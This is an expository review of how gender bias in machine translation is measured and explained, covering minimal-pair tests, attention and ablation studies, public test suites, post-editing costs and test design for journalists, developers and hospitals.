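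The masculine translations of the Basque word for *housekeeper* are surprising, because in tests from English, *housekeeper* is a standard example of a noun that systems make feminine even when the pronoun is *he*. The systems may have weaker associations with the Basque word because they were trained on much less Basque, and so fall back on the masculine. Differences between the Spanish and Italian nouns could also matter, and the study can't separate these explanations.

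The study also checked whether occupations with more women got more feminine translations. The correlation with Basque employment figures was 0.49 in Spanish and 0.42 in French for GPT-5, 0.39 and 0.36 for Google Translate, and only 0.19 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4. Extra training on Basque raised the Spanish correlation from 0.22 to 0.41 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A higher correlation doesn't mean balanced output, because GPT-5 matched the employment figures more closely than Claude Sonnet 4 but both preferred the masculine.

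In the opposite direction, into Basque, the gender of the person made little difference to translation quality. The researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish sentences and 155 English ones, and compared their Basque translations using two automatic scores. Five of the 60 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three.

Rescigno and colleagues annotated ordinary English sentences, in which many people have no job title, and their Italian translations by two of the models that Manna and colleagues tested. Where the English was ambiguous and the Italian showed a gender, TowerInstruct chose the masculine 86% of the time and mBART 88%. TowerInstruct's rate is higher than its Prior Bias of 75.2% on WinoMT, which makes sense because that dataset mentions nurses, housekeepers and secretaries far more often than everyday English does.

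The models scored much higher at following gender cues under the same annotation than on WinoMT. When the English showed that a person was a woman and the annotation could match her to a gendered Italian word, TowerInstruct got her gender right 104 times out of 112 and mBART 88 times out of 113. On WinoMT, their accuracy with *she* was 52.0% and 46.5%. The comparison isn't exact, since almost half of the English mentions of people had no match in the Italian. Still, WinoMT deliberately pairs women with jobs associated with men, so its low scores are a poor estimate of how often a system gets a woman's gender wrong in everyday text.

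### An older result: distillation

A 2021 study shows how training can make a masculine default stronger than it was in the data. It concerns distillation, in which a student model, usually smaller, learns from a teacher model's translations instead of human ones.

Vamvas and Sennrich counted how "doctor" was translated into German by humans, the teacher and the student. The share of translations using a common masculine form rose from 77.8% for humans to 83.5% for the teacher and 85.1% for the student, while the feminine share fell from 2.0% to 1.4% and then 1.1%. The rest of the human translations were neutral, rare or impossible to classify. The student in this comparison was as large as its teacher, so the change was not due to a smaller model having less room for rare words.

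Counts like these can't show whether translations were wrong, because translating "doctor" as masculine is often correct. So Vamvas and Sennrich also tested accuracy on WinoMT, comparing distilled models with others of the same overall translation quality. Distillation lowered accuracy for women by about 7.6 points in German and 5.2 in Russian. The loss didn't show up in the standard quality score.

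The models in that study are obsolete, but the technique is still current. The NLLB-200 model in the first table above is a distilled version of a larger one.

### Which systems have no paired results

All the MPA scores in the tables above come from open models with at most seven billion parameters, translating from English into Italian. The uncertainty results cover models with up to nine billion parameters. In the tests above, Google Translate, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 translated either from sources that give no gender or into Basque, which doesn't mark gender. Such tests can show a masculine default or a difference in quality, but not whether a system gives a noun the gender of the pronoun that refers to it.

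The Basque study ran GPT-5 with the least possible reasoning and DeepSeek's model with its reasoning switched off, so its results don't show how these systems translate with more reasoning. That reasoning might help a model link *she* to the mechanic, or detect that the English leaves the gender open.

No published gender test of the leading models of late 2026, paired or otherwise, had turned up by early December. Tower+'s accuracy of 86.9% in Spanish suggests that newer models follow an explicit pronoun much better than the six with MPA scores, and the leading models are far larger than Tower+. It is harder to guess how much of the masculine default remains when there is no pronoun, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both still defaulted to the masculine.

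## Finding out what caused the change

When a system translates *counselor* as masculine and *nurse* as feminine, changing the noun caused the difference, but the two nouns differ in more than the gender people associate with them. *Nurse* is the more common English word. *Counselor* is longer, and a translation system may split it into more pieces. The French *conseiller* can also mean an adviser or a town councillor, so it appears often in political text. French writers use *infirmière* far more often than *infirmier*. A tester has to rule out these other explanations before attributing the change in gender to a stereotype.

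### Rare words and split words

A word that was rare in the training text usually splits into more pieces. Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Translation Errors to Identify Information Flows*, measured the effect with French sentences such as *la boulangère a terminé son travail* (the baker has finished her work). *Son* can mean *his* or *her*, so the system has to get the gender of the English pronoun from *boulangère*. They trained a translation model on 4.8 million sentence pairs and recorded the probabilities it gave to *his* and *her*. The table shows the averages for feminine nouns.

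| Pieces in the French noun | Sentences | Probability of *her* | Probability of *his* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | .315 | .232 |
| 2 | 601 | .238 | .251 |
| 3 | 526 | .185 | .295 |
| 4 or more | 279 | .176 | .289 |

*Her* is correct in every row, but the model preferred it only when the noun was a single piece. For masculine nouns, the number of pieces made almost no difference. The model also split feminine nouns more often. About 10% of the feminine sentences had a one-piece noun, compared with about 25% of the masculine ones. A tester who compares a common noun with a rare one could therefore mistake the effect of rarity for a stereotype. But the experiment tested translation from French into English, so it is only indirect evidence about rare English nouns.

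Part of the masculine preference came from the English text alone. Wisniewski and colleagues trained a language model on just the English half of the data. After text such as "The baker has finished", it gave *his* about seven times the probability of *her*, although *his* was only twice as frequent in the training text. They argue that a translation model can often predict *his* correctly without using the French, so training does little to strengthen the link between the French noun and the English pronoun. To test this, they added a training penalty for choosing the wrong possessive. Accuracy on feminine nouns rose by two or three points, to about 35%, which supports their argument but leaves most of the errors unexplained.

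### Control substitutions for one pair

The tester can separate these explanations by trying more nouns in the same sentences. Suppose the tester writes 20 sentences without a gender cue and has the system translate each into French once with each of five nouns. The invented numbers below show how many of the 20 translations for each noun would be feminine under two explanations of the original flip.

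| Noun | Why the tester includes it | Feminine if the association with women is the cause | Feminine if word frequency is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | original noun | 20 | 20 |
| counselor | original noun | 1 | 1 |
| counsellor | same meaning, different spelling | 1 | 0 |
| farmer | about as common as *nurse*, but associated with men | 0 | 18 |
| beautician | much rarer than *nurse*, but associated with women | 19 | 1 |

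*Nurse* and *counselor* give the same result under both explanations, so the original pair can't show which is right, but *farmer* and *beautician* can. Both have masculine and feminine forms in French. Before using these nouns, the tester should check a word-frequency list and count each word's pieces. The tester should also use several nouns of each kind, because any single noun may have peculiarities.

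Comparing the two spellings of *counselor* tests whether something other than meaning affects the gender the system chooses. True synonyms are hard to find, so *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) uses 20 pairs of British and American forms, swapping them in both natural and template sentences. If the system gave *counsellor* and *counselor* different genders, their meaning could not be the cause. Using 20 sentences also guards against the flip being caused by something in one sentence, such as the mention of a hospital.

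To find out whether the system can write *infirmier* at all, the tester can add a masculine cue, as in "He is a nurse." If the French is still feminine, the masculine form may be too rare in the training text for the system to produce it. But this explanation overlaps with stereotyping. *Infirmière* is more common largely because most nurses are women, and its frequency is one way a system could learn to associate nursing with women.

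### How much harmless changes matter

Some changes in a translation have no interesting cause. *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) tested edits that should barely affect the rest of the sentence, such as removing an adverb or raising a number by at most five. Most translations changed only slightly, but a surprising number changed a lot. For the same kind of test, *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) reports major differences in 18% of translations by a recurrent network, an older design, and 13% of those by a Transformer, the design behind most current systems.

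Those models are old, and the percentages cover any change in wording, so they don't show how often gender changes. A tester can measure that by making edits that shouldn't affect gender and counting how often it changes anyway. If removing an adverb changes the gender of the role noun in 4% of sentences and swapping the noun changes it in 6%, the result is very weak evidence that the swap caused the changes.

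*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (2017) automates this kind of probing. Its program, SOCRAT, sends a system many altered versions of a sentence and works out which output words depend on which input words. It needs only the translations, so it works on commercial services. Microsoft's Azure service tended to use masculine French forms for doctors, professors, and smart or talented people, and feminine forms for dancers and for charming or compassionate people. SOCRAT linked the gendered French words to English words such as *nurse*, *doctor* and *charming*.

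### Which source words moved the choice

With access to the model, a tester can calculate saliency scores, which estimate how much each input word contributed to a prediction. An ordinary score for the German article *der* reflects everything that made *der* likely, including German's need for an article there. A contrastive score estimates how much each word led the model to choose *der* over *die*. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) gives an example in which a French pronoun refers to a vase. The English word *vase* made the masculine *il* likely, but the preference for *il* over the feminine *elle* also depended on the masculine phrase *nouveau vase*, which the model had already written.

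Hackenbuchner and colleagues applied this to gender in *What Triggers my Model?*, using their 60 ambiguous natural sentences. OPUS-MT translated each into German, and the researchers wrote a second version with the opposite gender. They used *Inseq* (2023), a software toolkit, to score every English word at the first point where the two German versions differ, for example at *der* or *die*. They left out the role noun, articles and punctuation to see what the context contributed.

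One sentence describes a chance for a scotch maker "to engage more deeply with a consumer". The context words that scored highest for the gender of *consumer* were *scotch* (.079), *maker* (.075) and *engage* (.052). A sentence's scores add up to 1 before the exclusions, so even the most influential context word had a small share.

Across all the sentences, 31% of the high-scoring words were nouns and 29% were verbs. Most were grammatically close to the role noun. The researchers also asked 20 people per sentence to mark any words that affected their impression of the person's gender. Compared with the high-scoring words, the words people marked were more often names and adjectives, and tended to be further from the role noun.

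Despite these differences, in 82% of sentences the word with the highest score was one that at least one person had marked. The best result, 83%, came from taking the highest-scoring words that together made up 20% of a sentence's total score. This comparison is lenient because a word counts if even one of 20 people marked it. When at least two people had to have marked the word, the overlap fell to 68%. The paper doesn't report how often a randomly chosen word would match, and agreement among the annotators was only fair (a kappa of .36).

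The overlap also doesn't mean that the model and the annotators reached the same conclusions. OPUS-MT made the person masculine in 88% of sentences, while most annotators saw a woman in 33%. Since only about seven translations were feminine, the scores mostly apply to masculine choices, which the model might have made regardless of context. The version presented in May 2026 adds Spanish, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues again report a noticeable overlap with human perceptions. In June 2026 they published a similar analysis of part of their larger dataset, GAND.

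Saliency scores are estimates, and the direct way to check them is to delete the highest-scoring input and translate again. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) did this for speech translation, where the input is sound. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the input turned feminine translations masculine in more than 60% of the cases covered in each of the three languages tested, French, Italian and Spanish. The highest-scoring input therefore mattered for the feminine forms.

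### Attention to *he* and *she*

Another approach is to examine attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different words. Each layer contains several attention heads. For each word the model processes, a head gives a weight to every word available to it, and the weights add up to 1. A high weight on *she* while the model processes *librarian* suggests that the head is passing on information about the librarian's gender.

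Manna and colleagues (2025) measured the attention weights between role nouns and pronouns in the encoders of three models. They used only he/she pairs in which the model had given the noun the right gender both times. The sentences average about 13 words, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each word a weight of about .08. The researchers looked for heads with weights well above that. OPUS-MT had one, in the second of its six layers. NLLB-200 and mBART, which are larger, each had at least two, in deeper layers, and also had much higher Minimal Pair Accuracy. The researchers suggest that processing the gender cue in several layers may help, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only three models, which also differ in size and training.

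*She* produced stronger and more concentrated attention than *he*, especially in OPUS-MT and mBART. In NLLB-200, some attention heads responded more to *she* and others to *he*.

In March 2026 Manna and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct. Two attention heads in layer 15 stood out. The table gives their average attention to *she* while the model was writing the role noun that *she* refers to, and while it was writing the noun for the other person in the sentence.

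| Model | Head 10, right person | Head 10, other person | Head 25, right person | Head 25, other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | .11 | .01 | .12 | .02 |
| TowerBase | .17 | .02 | .16 | .01 |
| TowerInstruct | .19 | .04 | .16 | .03 |

The figures for the other person serve as a control. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", these heads gave *her* much less weight for the nurse than for the doctor. A head that responded to any nearby pronoun would have given it equal weight for both, so these heads were tracking whom the pronoun referred to.

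Most of the rise in attention came between Llama2 and TowerBase, but the masculine default weakened only in TowerInstruct, after instruction tuning. Manna and colleagues conclude that the earlier training made the model better at finding the pronoun, and that instruction tuning taught it to use what it found. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if the rise in attention were unrelated to the change in the output.

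### Why these weights don't show a cause

An attention weight shows which word a head takes information from, but not how much that information affects the translation or whether it also arrives by another route. Wisniewski and colleagues found a similar gap between the information a model stores and the information it uses. A simple classifier could recover the French noun's gender from the model's internal representation of almost any word in the sentence, yet the model still wrote the wrong English pronoun for most feminine nouns.

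Studying only successful pairs also leaves unclear whether head 10 behaves differently when the translation fails. If it gave *she* the same weight when the system translated the mechanic as masculine, that weight could not explain the successes. The successful pairs are also a skewed sample. Most of OPUS-MT's successful pairs involved jobs associated with women, so most of the *she* sentences fitted the stereotype and most of the *he* sentences contradicted it. The stronger attention to *she* could therefore reflect familiar combinations such as *librarian* and *she* rather than the pronoun's gender.

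Comparisons between models can also mislead, because each model succeeds on different pairs. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna et al., November 2026) corrects for this by comparing Llama2 and TowerInstruct only on pairs that both got right. Attention to *she*, averaged over all heads, was higher in TowerInstruct than in Llama2 for all four target languages, while attention to *he* was not.

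### Testing cause by changing the model's internals

To show that a head causes the right gender, a researcher has to change what the head does and see whether the translation changes. Activation patching, which Manna and colleagues recommended in 2025, suits minimal pairs well because the two inputs match word for word apart from the pronoun:

1. Run the sentence with *she* and save the output of every attention head.
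2. Run the sentence with *he*, but replace the output of one head with the saved output from the *she* sentence. Leave everything else as it was.
3. Compare the probabilities of the Italian articles *il* and *la* with those from an ordinary run.

Suppose the model gives *la* a probability of .85 with *she* and .05 with *he*, and patching one head from *she* into *he* raises the second probability to .29. The pronoun's full effect is .80 and the patch reproduces .24 of it, so this head accounts for about 30% of the effect. Patching from *he* into *she* shows how much the feminine translation depends on the head.

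A search up to early December 2026 found no published study that patches activations for gender in translation. The closest is the November paper, which switches attention heads off by setting their output to zero (ablation). The researchers ranked the heads in three translation models by their attention to the pronoun, then switched off the top one, the top two, and so on up to 20. At each step they recorded the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles. The flip rates below are the share of correct choices that changed to the other gender, with ranges for Italian, French and Spanish.

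| Model | Heads switched off | Flips with *she* | Flips with *he* |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 to 6 of 1,024 | 74% to 79% | 4% to 10% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 to 17 of 672 | 50% to 52% | 5% to 8% |
| TowerPlus | 7 to 16 of 672 | 19% to 28% | about 1% |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads changed the probabilities very little, which is good evidence that a few heads help cause feminine translations. Heads 10 and 25 of layer 15 were again among those with the strongest attention to *she* in TowerInstruct. TowerPlus (Tower+) lost the fewest feminine forms and had the highest Minimal Pair Accuracy of the three (87% in Spanish), which suggests it has more than one route for gender information.

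*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* interprets the difference between *she* and *he* as a correction mechanism, in which the model writes the masculine unless something overrides it. The results fit that account, but they don't show that the heads don't use *he*, because a model that loses the pronoun falls back on the masculine, which is correct for *he* anyway. Sentences in which *he* contradicts the stereotype are more informative. In French, GemmaX2 flipped 18.8% of these to the feminine, against 0.6% of the sentences in which *he* fitted the stereotype, so some of the same heads were probably carrying information about *he* as well.

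Ablation sets a head's output to zero, which puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Patching would reduce this problem, because it gives the head an output that it really produced for a nearly identical sentence. The random heads are also a weak control, since many heads in a large model may do little at that moment. A stronger control would switch off heads that attend strongly to other words. The researchers also chose how many heads to report for each model after seeing where its curve levelled off, and they again used only successful pairs.

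All of these internal tests change or remove information about a pronoun, so they don't explain why *nurse* comes out feminine when the sentence has no cue. Patching would be harder to interpret in that case. If a researcher copied the model's representation of *nurse* into the *counselor* sentence, the French might well change to *infirmière*, but the patch would carry over the profession along with the gender. The researcher would still need control nouns such as *farmer* and *beautician* to separate the two.

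## When a few pairs are enough and when a large test suite is needed

One sentence can show that a fault exists. If a system makes the mechanic masculine when it translates "The mechanic called because she had finished", it can ignore a pronoun. A tester who wants to know why a system treats a particular word as it does can work with a few dozen sentences. Measuring how often the system ignores pronouns, or whether another system does so less often, takes many more.

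The number of pairs also limits which faults the tester will see at all. If a fault affects a share p of all pairs, and the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n pairs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects half of all pairs has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five pairs. A fault that affects 5% of pairs has only a 40% chance of appearing in ten, and the tester needs 59 pairs to raise that chance to 95%.

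Large suites often consist of minimal pairs too, but they use a fixed scoring procedure and their sentences are chosen differently.

### Five larger suites

*Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) introduces SimpleGEN, a set of 1,332 short English sentences to translate into Spanish and German. The sentences come from templates, and each contains a word that shows the person's gender, as in "That physician is a funny lady!" A program checks the translated job title against a small dictionary of masculine and feminine forms and marks it correct, incorrect or inconclusive. Four commercial systems all translated "physician" into Spanish as the masculine *médico*, although each also translated "lady" as *mujer* or *dama*.

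*Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2022) covers 20 target languages, including Latvian, Hebrew and Urdu. Its 82-rule grammar generates sentences such as "My nurse is a good father", in sets of 1,536, 59,520 and 1,800,006. None of the four models tested got more than 74% right in any language. With the largest model, accuracy fell more for women than for men in all 20 languages when the person's gender didn't match the one usually associated with the job.

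The largest set contains less evidence than its size suggests, because its sentences use so few different nouns. The published results cover 38 occupations, with about 47,000 sentences for each. The scoring also checks only the gender of the job title, not whether the title is correct. One of the examples marked correct translates "My sister is a carpenter" as "Mi hermana es carpenteria", a misspelling of the Spanish word for carpentry.

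*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) uses real sentences from Wikipedia, which professionals translated into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. One part has 300 pairs, in which a person rewrote the English for the other gender, so that "his family" becomes "her family" and "dour monks" become "dour nuns". Another part has 1,100 sentences about people whose gender is clear only from the preceding sentences.

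In MT-GenEval, each source sentence has a human translation for each gender, and a system's translation is wrong if it contains a word found only in the one for the other gender. A pair counts as correct only if both translations pass. This method needs no aligner or morphological analyser, but a wrongly gendered synonym that the human translator didn't use can pass, and so can a translation that leaves the person out. On the sentences with earlier context, the scores matched human judgments fairly well (F-scores of 0.80 to 0.89). Currey and colleagues have no such comparison for the pairs because their annotators disagreed too much.

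The fourth suite, mGeNTE, tests whether a system can avoid gender when the English does. As *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* explains, it extends an earlier English–Italian set to Spanish, German and Greek, with 1,500 European Parliament sentences for each language. Half of the sentences contain a gender cue and should get a gendered translation, while the rest should get a neutral one. Professional translators wrote a neutral version of every translation, such as *le persone pensionate* (retired people) in place of the masculine *i pensionati* (pensioners).

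A language model judges each translation, because matching words against the neutral versions would not work as a score. When three translators neutralised the same sentence, all three wrote the same thing only 9% to 15% of the time, depending on the language. The five open models in the study were good at recognising which sentences left gender open, but they often labelled a sentence neutral and then translated it with gendered words.

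*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) contains 806 French sentences about 62 occupations, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version, for a total of 2,418 entries with English counterparts. The inclusive versions use the pronoun *iel* for the English singular *they*, and forms such as *diététicien.ne* for a dietitian. Language models drafted the sentences and people edited them.

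Jourdan and colleagues had four models translate the 806 inclusive entries and counted the translations that contained any inclusive form. With a plain instruction to translate, the count was between zero and five. Longer instructions raised it to 86 for the best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. However, 310 of the 806 English sentences contain no *they* or other cue, and these sentences also appear with masculine and feminine French translations, so an inclusive form is only one acceptable answer for them. The other 496 sentences call for an inclusive form, and the best model used one in at most 17% of those.

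All five suites start from English, and newer work fills some of the gaps. The Basque tests of 2026 translate both from and into Basque, which has no grammatical gender. *Glitter*, by Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, contains English–German passages of several sentences, with professional translations in three gender-fair styles, including neutral rewording and the German gender star. MT-GenEval is still in use. *FairQE* tested on it in April 2026 and removed the earlier sentences from its contextual part to make the gender ambiguous.

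### What single-sentence accuracy leaves out

Renduchintala and Williams report results for single sentences, and their best model got 73% of them right in German. Their sentences could also be paired, with *father* in one and *mother* in the other. The model could have got both sentences right in anywhere from 46% to 73% of the German pairs. In Urdu, where it got 44% of single sentences right, the range is 0% to 44%.

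An accuracy near 50% is even less informative. Translators judged three commercial systems on the MT-GenEval sentences where only earlier context makes the person's gender clear, and accuracy ranged from 50.5% in Arabic to 61.3% in Hindi. Half the people in these sentences are women, so a system that made everybody masculine would score about 50%.

Even a pair score can miss a difference between two translations if it covers only gendered words. One of Currey and colleagues' models gave both parents the right gender in German, but its translation of "I wanted my mother back" meant "I took care of my mother". With *father* in the same sentence, the German meant "I wanted my father", which is much closer to the English.

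Currey and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing the masculine and feminine halves of their pairs on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The three commercial systems scored 9.6 points higher on the masculine half, averaged over the eight languages. Wrongly gendered words account for part of that gap, since they also reduce the overlap. But a German speaker who read the most extreme cases found that most also differed in quality in parts of the sentence unrelated to gender.

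### A small set and a large suite compared

| Criterion | 10 to 50 pairs of the tester's own | A large suite |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a cause | Good. The tester can add control nouns for the one word in question. | Limited to the contrasts that its makers built in, usually *he* and *she*. |
| Estimating how often a fault occurs | Poor. With 30 pairs the margin of error is up to 18 points. | Better. With MT-GenEval's 300 pairs it is up to 6 points, but only for text like the suite's. |
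| Natural text | As natural as the tester makes it. | Real sentences in MT-GenEval and mGeNTE, templates or a grammar in SimpleGEN and the 20-language set. |
| Several people per sentence | Easy to write, though a person has to score them. | Rare. MT-GenEval leaves out sentences with people of different genders. The makers of mGeNTE edited such sentences so that one form fits everyone. |
| Languages covered | Any that the tester or a helper reads well. | One to 20 target languages, nearly always from English. |
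| Neutral and non-binary forms | Easy to include. | Neutral forms in mGeNTE, inclusive ones in FairTranslate and Glitter. |
| Cost | A few hours. | Free to download, but the tester pays for thousands of translations and has to check the scoring by hand. |
| Resistance to being trained on | High if the sentences are new and private. | Low after publication, except where a grammar can generate new sentences. |

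Currey and colleagues note that commercial systems may have been trained on Wikipedia, the source of their test sentences. A system trained on a suite's sentences or answers may do better on them than on new text. Adding more sentences doesn't solve that problem, and it doesn't correct bad sentences either, as the invented Icelandic job titles in *GAMBIT+* showed.

### The case for small sets, and against them

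A small set takes little effort to make, anyone who reads both languages can check it, and it works on a commercial service that shows only its translations. It can also test something that no suite's maker thought of. A suite built around job titles, for example, would not test the word "partner". In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues describe translating "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French with DeepL, Google Translate, ChatGPT and Gemini in August 2024. The girl's partner was masculine in all 12 translations.

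The same test shows how easily a small set misleads. The girl's partner was masculine in translation, but so was the boy's in 10 of 12 translations, the exceptions being Google Translate's Italian and German. A masculine default explains most of this, as Savoldi and colleagues suggest. A tester who had tried only the girl would have wrongly reported an assumption that couples are heterosexual.

A second weakness of hand-picked sentences is that the people who pick them usually know what they hope to find. Somebody who tries 40 sentences and publishes the worst three has shown that the system can fail, but readers will take the three as typical. To avoid this, the tester can write the sentences before seeing any output and publish all the results.

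Small sets also tend to use the same few words, which developers know. Google Translate and DeepL may show both a masculine and a feminine version of "I am a doctor", but they usually give only one version of a longer text, so a tester who tries only the short sentence may wrongly conclude that the problem is gone. New nouns in sentences of ordinary length are a better test.

A set of a few hundred sentences can be a useful middle ground. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) translated 288 WinoMT sentences into German, where the noun itself shows the gender. Five commercial translation systems and GPT-4o-mini then translated the German into Spanish, French, Italian, Ukrainian, Russian, Arabic and Hebrew. The systems only had to preserve the gender marked in the German, yet Google Translate turned *die Managerin* into the masculine *el gerente*.

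In Spanish, GPT-4o-mini got 95.8% of the genders right and Google Translate 66.8%. With 288 sentences, the margin of error on the lower figure is about five percentage points, so the set is easily large enough to separate these two systems. It is too small to rank GPT-4o-mini above SYSTRAN, which scored 94.1%, because they differ by only five sentences.

The set is also too small for most questions about stereotypes. Kappl compares 121 sentences that match the job's gender stereotype with 121 that contradict it, and the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to 13 points. The average gap across all systems and languages was 8.5 points. The direction of the gap is plausible, but the figures for each system and language are mostly too uncertain to interpret.

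### No simple fix

Good tests matter more because gender bias in machine translation has no standard remedy. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 133 papers on gender in machine translation, published from 2016 to 2024, and found "no clear winner" among the 51 that propose a way to reduce bias. The proposals include retraining on balanced data, editing the numerical representations of words, rewriting the finished translation and giving a language model better instructions. Researchers mostly tested their proposals on narrow benchmarks or in a few languages, so the results are hard to compare.

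Most of the tests in the review have similar limits. Of the 133 papers, 118 work with single sentences and 105 treat gender as binary. English–German appears in 58 papers, while each language pair outside the 25 most studied appears only once or twice. Offering several versions of a translation soon becomes impractical. The review cites work by Vanmassenhove and Monti in which realistic sentences about several people had more than ten possible translations.

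Savoldi and colleagues conclude that no single technical fix is likely, partly because people disagree about what an unbiased translation would be. That argument is convincing for ambiguous sentences, where masculine, feminine and neutral forms all have defenders. It is weaker for sentences with an explicit *she*, where nobody disputes the right answer and training can help a system find it. Manna and colleagues found that instruction tuning made a model better at using context, although the language models they tested did not generally beat older encoder-decoder models.

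### What errors cost the people who correct them

Accuracy scores also don't measure the work of correcting a wrong gender. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured that work by having 88 people, mostly professional translators and the rest high-school students, correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish and German. For each sentence, one person edited the translation to refer to women and another edited it to refer to men, so any difference in effort came from the gender.

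On average, correcting a set of 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes for the feminine version and 1 hour 8 minutes for the masculine. The participants changed 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine, and only 64 to make them masculine. The feminine version took 12.7 edits per hundred words, about three times the masculine version's 4.0, although the paper's summary gives the ratio as four. The gap was smallest where the English contained a gender cue. For professionals working into Italian, the feminine version of these sentences took 36% longer than the masculine, compared with 178% longer for similar sentences without a cue.

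The study also estimated prices for the Italian sets, which average 5,629 words. Under a common scheme that pays more for heavier correction, the feminine version would cost €202.63 and the masculine €177.30. The scheme pays 35% of the full word rate below 10 edits per hundred words and 40% from 10 to 20, and the feminine version averaged 10.92. If that average had been below 10, the prices would have been equal and the extra correction would have gone unpaid, as it also does when a client pays a fixed rate per word.

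The study also compared the effort of correcting each sentence with an automatic bias score, the difference in BLEU between the masculine and feminine versions. The correlation was only −0.19 for the number of edits and −0.18 for time, so a BLEU gap is a poor predictor of how much correction a system's output will need. The study did not test Minimal Pair Accuracy, which might do better because a failed pair normally means a word that somebody has to change.

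### Three choices

A journalist who wants to know whether a translation app assumes that doctors are men needs only eight jobs, four held mostly by women and four mostly by men. The journalist puts each job into five everyday sentences, written in advance, and makes three versions of each sentence, one with no gender cue, one with *she* and one with *he*. That gives 120 translations, which a native speaker can read in an afternoon. If the app runs on a language model, the journalist should repeat the test several times.

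Suppose 34 of the 40 sentences without a cue come out masculine, and so do 15 of the 40 with *she*. The journalist can report that the app made a woman masculine in 15 of the 40 sentences tried, and can print all of them with the date. The journalist can't report that "the app gets women wrong 38% of the time", because these sentences don't represent text in general. Nor can the journalist recommend a rival that made 12 such errors, since a difference of three in 40 could easily be due to chance.

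A small test set is nearly useless to a developer comparing two versions of a system, because the differences that matter are often a few points. In the SimpleGEN study, whose models are from 2021, one way of speeding up an English–German system was to move four of the decoder's six layers to the encoder. This cut translation time by 46% and lowered BLEU only from 27.2 to 27.1. But accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 39.7% to 32.6%, which a developer looking only at speed and BLEU would have missed. Combining several speed-up methods cut translation time by 80%, but accuracy for women in jobs associated with men fell from 31.6% to 14.8%.

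On 20 anti-stereotypical sentences, the old version would get about eight right on average and the new one six or seven, a difference the developer would not notice. Detecting a seven-point drop reliably takes about 300 sentences if both versions translate the same ones and only one version is correct on a fifth of them, and about 700 if they translate different ones. The developer should therefore run a test suite on both versions. WinoMT's he/she pairs show whether the system follows pronouns, their neutral versions show which gender it chooses by default, and MT-GenEval shows whether the result holds on real sentences.

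A small private set is still useful as a quick check after every change, especially if it includes pairs drawn from user complaints. The developer can tune the system on MT-GenEval's 2,400 development sentences but should keep the test sentences out of training, or the next comparison will be unreliable.

Public test suites can help a buyer choosing a system for a hospital to drop the worst candidates, but the hospital's patients may speak languages that no suite covers, and medical letters are very different from template sentences. A letter may also mention several people, such as a patient, a parent, a nurse and a surgeon, and high general quality scores do not guarantee that a reader can tell them apart. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) had people count the individuals mentioned in translations from English into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and systems with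 good quality scores did not reliably produce translations that let readers count correctly.

The buyer needs a test made from the hospital's own documents. One way is to take 150 sentences from letters with the names removed, add a second version of each with the patient's gender changed, and have two medical translators per language mark every error and record how long the corrections take. Some sentences, such as those about a pregnant patient, won't make sense with the gender changed, and the buyer should replace those. If a system makes no gender errors in the 300 translations, its true error rate on such text is probably below about 1%. That may still be too high without a human check if a wrong gender could lead a nurse to the wrong patient's notes.

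The translators should mark other errors as well as gender. Kappl cites a 2014 study in which Google Translate turned "Your child is fitting", meaning that the child is having a seizure, into Swahili for "Your child is dead". Systems have improved greatly since then, but a mistake like that matters more than any number of nurses translated as masculine, so the buyer should weight errors by the harm they could do before comparing totals. Online services also change without notice, so the hospital should keep the 300 sentences private and run them again after each major update.
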